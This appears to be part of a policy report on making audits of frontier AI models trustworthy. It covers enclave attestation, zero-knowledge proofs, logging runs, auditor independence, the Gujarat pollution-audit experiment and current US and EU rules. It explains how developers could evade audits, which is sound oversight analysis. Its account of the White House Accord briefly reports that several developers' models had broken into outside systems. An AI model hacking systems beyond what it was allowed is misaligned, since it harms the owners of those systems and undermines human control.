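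The deployed product may also have different tools or standing instructions, even if the weights are identical. A developer could include the instructions in its commitment, as Song proposes, which would make any change to them detectable. Song's system doesn't check whether the information a tool returns is true. The chatbot in the filter experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which the enclave contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore covered the program that sent the request but not the model that answered it.

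Trust in the hardware is the hardest of these for an outsider to settle. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chips protect against. In an audit, the people with physical access to the machine may work for the audited company. Renting the enclave from a cloud provider helps, as long as the provider has no stake in the result. Running the audit on two vendors' hardware would make a score harder to forge, but a weakness in either vendor's hardware could then leak the model and the test.

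Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip vendor, but the software still has to be correct. Solberg tried a forgery that changed every word a small model produced. Sable rejected it, but would have accepted it if one numerical limit in the code had been looser. Anthropic has proofs, checked by machine, that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but it has only tested the programs that implement the protocol.

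### Logging every run

The second gap is that a developer could withhold runs, for example by attesting ten and publishing only the lowest score. This is the gap that better record-keeping could narrow.

To prevent this, the developer would first register the test by publishing a commitment to its plan. The enclave would then enter the hashes of the model and test in a public log before asking the first question, and add the score when it finished. Everyone could see a start without a score. It might only mean the machine had crashed, but the developer would have to explain it. Someone other than the developer should keep a copy of the log so that entries can't disappear.

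Schnabl and colleagues' log records finished audits, so it would also need an entry for the start of each audit. Any count of audits has to be kept outside the enclave, because the enclave starts each session with an empty memory to stop data leaking from one session to the next.

A developer that picks its own random numbers could also try many and keep the most convenient answers. In Sable, the random numbers depend partly on a number the client supplies, so an auditor can prevent this by issuing one such number per registered run.

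All of this covers only runs inside enclaves, so a developer that has the questions can still run the test privately first. Accounting for all of a company's computing power, as proposed for the highest assurance levels, would hardly help, because a 200-question test uses too little of it to notice. A secret test written by the auditor works much better. In *Attestable Audits*, every enclave has a new key, so the auditor must encrypt the test again for each run and knows how many runs there were.

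### What is in use

Companies can already rent enclaves from Amazon and Google, but the audit systems built on secure hardware, including the one that AISI and Anthropic tried, are still prototypes. According to noze, the best evidence from everyday use that a company can show an auditor is a log, and Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI models records requests and answers only if the customer turns logging on. If the company keeps the log itself, the auditor is still relying on evidence the company supplied.

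Zero-knowledge proofs are further from everyday use. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and judged that they still needed research and development. FlashProve has since shown that proofs can handle a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but it too is a prototype (Pogorelec, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could eventually expose a service that secretly substitutes another model, or help governments check that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

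Computation is less of an obstacle for hiring software. A model like the ones pymetrics trained on data from 50 to 100 employees is tiny compared with a language model, and even the older proof systems could probably handle it. An employer could then prove its impact ratios without showing anyone the applicants' records.

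## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Secure hardware can prove which model was tested, but somebody still has to decide which tests matter and what the scores mean. If the developer chooses and pays that person, the report can favour the developer even if every number in it is correct.

### How an accurate report becomes a favourable one

Auditors disagree about borderline cases, and a company can exploit this. Suppose five firms are qualified to audit a developer's safeguards, and the safeguards are weak enough that each firm has a 60% chance of objecting to them. If the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The developer can ask each firm how it would approach the work and hire the one that sounds most lenient. Accountants call this opinion shopping, and it can work even if all five firms are honest.

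An auditor usually wants a second contract after the first, and this affects small judgements, such as whether to call a weakness "significant" or "minor", or whether to spend the last week on an awkward question. The accounting profession's international ethics code treats dependence on one client as a threat to independence, and for listed companies it sets a threshold of 15% of the firm's fees for two years running. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the White House's 2026 accord, for equal fees, would get 17% of its fees from each. A big firm with hundreds of other clients would be well below the threshold, but it would probably know less about frontier models, the most capable ones.

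Refusing a developer's money makes an assessor more independent, but the assessor still relies on the developer for access. METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, yet Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews and has no general duty to invite METR back. An assessor in that position has to think about next year's access. METR still criticised Anthropic's evidence, so assessors can resist this pressure, but readers can't see the reviews that a developer never requested. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

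Contract terms can remove some of the pressure on an auditor. For example, pymetrics paid for its whole audit before seeing the findings, so it could no longer withhold the fee, but it had still chosen its auditors.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from audits of factory smoke and waste water in western India. Since the 1990s, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The regulator licensed the auditors and could revoke their licences.

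Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

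- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The researchers also took their own measurements at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just under the legal limit. The usual price of an audit was often too low to pay for real measurements, so some auditors may not have taken any.

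Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants assigned to them than for the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

At the end of the experiment, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could now find them.

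The researchers introduced random assignment, a better fee and the possibility of a repeat measurement together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the effect. A government that copied only the cheapest part might see a much smaller effect. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

### How much of this carries over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat made up readings, which is cruder than anything described at the start of this section. But the incentive is the same, and if it can lead auditors to invent numbers, it could presumably also lead them to word their findings too favorably.

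New York's hiring audits are the closest match to the Gujarat audits. The city sets the formula, the arithmetic is easy, and eleven firms produced the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the city could plausibly assign auditors from a list. Repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat the second team put its own equipment in the chimney, but a second auditor in New York who received the same file from the same employer would get the same ratios, including any mistake caused by missing applicants. To repeat the measurement independently, the second auditor would have to start from the records in the hiring software.

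Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons or for sabotage, and they are not interchangeable, because some specialise in one danger. If four are qualified and two have recently worked for the developer, a random draw would choose between the remaining two. The draw would still have some value, because the developer couldn't pick the assessor most likely to give a favourable opinion, and an assessor couldn't earn the next job by being lenient.

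Paying for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Two competent teams measuring the concentration of smoke should get similar readings, but two testing the same AI model may not, as the gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for one Claude model suggests. If a bonus depended on matching a second team's result, an assessor who tried harder could lose it. Repeat runs would suit tests with fixed questions and settings, but there is no second reading to compare with a judgement that catastrophic risk is "very low".

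### Other remedies and their price

A third party could choose the auditor instead of the developer, either at random or on merit. This would require an office to do the matching, and each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works. Developers would object, with some justification, that they can't give an unfamiliar auditor access to their model weights. A rule could let them reject a limited number of candidates for stated security reasons.

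Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and after the 2008 financial crisis the U.S. Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to bonds. Congress reduced this to a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never set up an assignment system.

Developers could pay a levy into a pooled fund, which would then pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so yearly audits of six companies would cost at least $6 million a year in total, which is very little for businesses of that size. But someone has to set the fee, and if it's too low, the fund will buy the sort of audit that Gujarat's plants were buying. A fund also changes little if the developer still picks the auditor, since a lenient firm would still get more work.

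**Cooling-off periods** stop people from moving straight between an auditor and the company it audits. If a listed company hires a member of its audit team for a top finance job, American law bars the auditor from continuing for a year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, because an auditor may also go easy on a former employer. The burden falls mainly on staff, for whom a year away from frontier models is a long time. The restrictions would also shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors, since many of the people who understand these models learned about them at the developers.

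Under accreditation, an outside body would certify that an auditor has the skills and procedures to do the work. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a firm good at testing security wouldn't automatically qualify to assess biological risks. The fees and paperwork would fall on auditors and burden small newcomers most. Accreditation is good at keeping out incompetent auditors, but it does much less to reduce an auditor's dependence on the client. Gujarat's auditors were licensed, and so was EY when it audited Wirecard.

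The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and can fine them or bar them from auditing those companies. Levies on listed companies and brokers fund most of its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI that could withdraw auditors' accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. It could be far smaller because it would have a handful of audits to inspect rather than thousands.

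PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They select many audits for review because those audits look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Two decades of inspections haven't made auditing reliable, but without them nobody would know how often audits fall short.

Auditors can also try to game an overseer. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect and reworked some of the files. The lists came from people inside the PCAOB, including some who were moving to KPMG. An AI overseer would hire from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors it inspects, so it would need its own cooling-off rules.

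If people harmed by a careless audit could sue the auditor, a lenient report could cost the auditor money. Courts have been wary of allowing such suits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence over accounts the lender had relied on, because it feared unlimited claims from people the auditor had never dealt with. Later laws gave investors more ways to sue.

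If auditors could be sued over their audits, they would need insurance and would pass the cost on to their clients. They would also write more cautious and less useful reports. A small non-profit couldn't survive one large claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice, but not for others. That distinction seems sensible, although AI auditing doesn't yet have much established practice.

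Of these, the two most worth trying soon are having someone other than the developer assign the auditor and having an overseer redo a sample of the auditor's work. They are the closest to what the researchers changed in Gujarat. Accreditation is easier to introduce and will probably come first.

### What the law requires of frontier developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

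| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the outside assessor | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The developer | The developer |
| Guaranteed access | None | None | "Adequate" access and time | None |
| What the developer publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Nothing required |
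| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Neither state requires an audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 instead makes developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also state in each model's report how far outside evaluators took part, and a developer could comply by reporting that none did.

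The law does make a developer's own promises binding. A developer breaks the law if its framework says that outsiders will test each model and it then skips the tests. It also breaks the law if it makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Unfortunately, binding promises give cautious developers a reason to promise less. The largest fine for a single violation is also about the same as the price of one moderate-assurance audit.

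The EU Code goes furthest on outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because there are so few evaluators. The developer still chooses the evaluator. The developer's full report on the model goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, but the public may get only a summary.

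Europe also has a fallback that doesn't depend on the developer's choice. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand the access needed for the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers and restrict a model's sale. These powers apply even to Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security.

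None of the four rules makes a release depend on the outside assessor's approval. Proposals for a U.S. federal law haven't settled the question either. OpenAI has suggested a mandatory pre-release test by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would take the choice of tester away from the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under that plan CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore not delay a release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, has a subtitle that covers "Independent Verification", transparency and whistleblower protection.

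### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, after a summer in which several developers' models had broken into outside systems, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The agreement is about a page long and consists mostly of what it calls "four layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out almost in full:

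1. Each company runs "robust internal controls" on its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and have to ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the wording quoted by the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).
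4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

The auditor's job under the third layer is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a filter operates as intended even if it was designed to stop only the crudest requests for help with a weapon. A stricter text would have required the auditor to assess whether the controls are good enough, or at least set a standard to judge them by.

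The fourth layer is the most promising because an auditor who reports to independent directors is less exposed to pressure from the managers whose work is under review. American law already requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor. Under the Accord, the committee receives the reports but does not choose the auditor or control the fee. Directors are also not always independent of the people they oversee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

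Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the deal "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but it allows for them later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the agreement was only "a start". The Accord has no penalties of its own, though a signatory that broke its promise would face bad publicity, and the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a falsely advertised audit as deception.

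The Accord gave no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in a meeting on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
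| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Companies must hire an auditor a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditor will check, so the contract may fix the scope of the audit before anyone knows what the controls should achieve. They also have only four weeks from the meeting to hire one, which favours firms they already work with. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The commitment to hold the board meeting is even weaker, since each company only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

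The statement also describes the auditor's task differently. It says the companies will hire the auditor "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader than assessing whether controls operate as intended and might mean continuous work, but each company can interpret the phrase as it prefers.

### The auditors' own interest

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Accord has come from firms that would like to do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and has certified Workday's management of its AI. The article discloses that Schellman offers the services it discusses.

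*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It argues that a credible market would protect both the public and careful auditors, keeping the latter "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. The commentary is frank about this commercial interest, and Gujarat's experience supports the point about undercutting, since honest auditors there had to compete with prices too low to pay for measurements.

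The criticism of the Accord's text is valid regardless of who makes it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly complains that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The interest is more apparent in the remedies Desai wants, which are minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Established firms already hold such accreditations and could get them more easily than a new group of specialists could.

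Desai also praises a joint product from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. An insurer has a reason to want accurate tests, because it pays when an agent it insures does damage. But AIUC also earns money by selling the certificate and the policy.

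Non-profit assessors also have interests at stake. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which would gain access and influence from the audits their paper recommends. But the paper does call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Desai's measures would make the auditor more competent and its conflicts of interest more visible, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.
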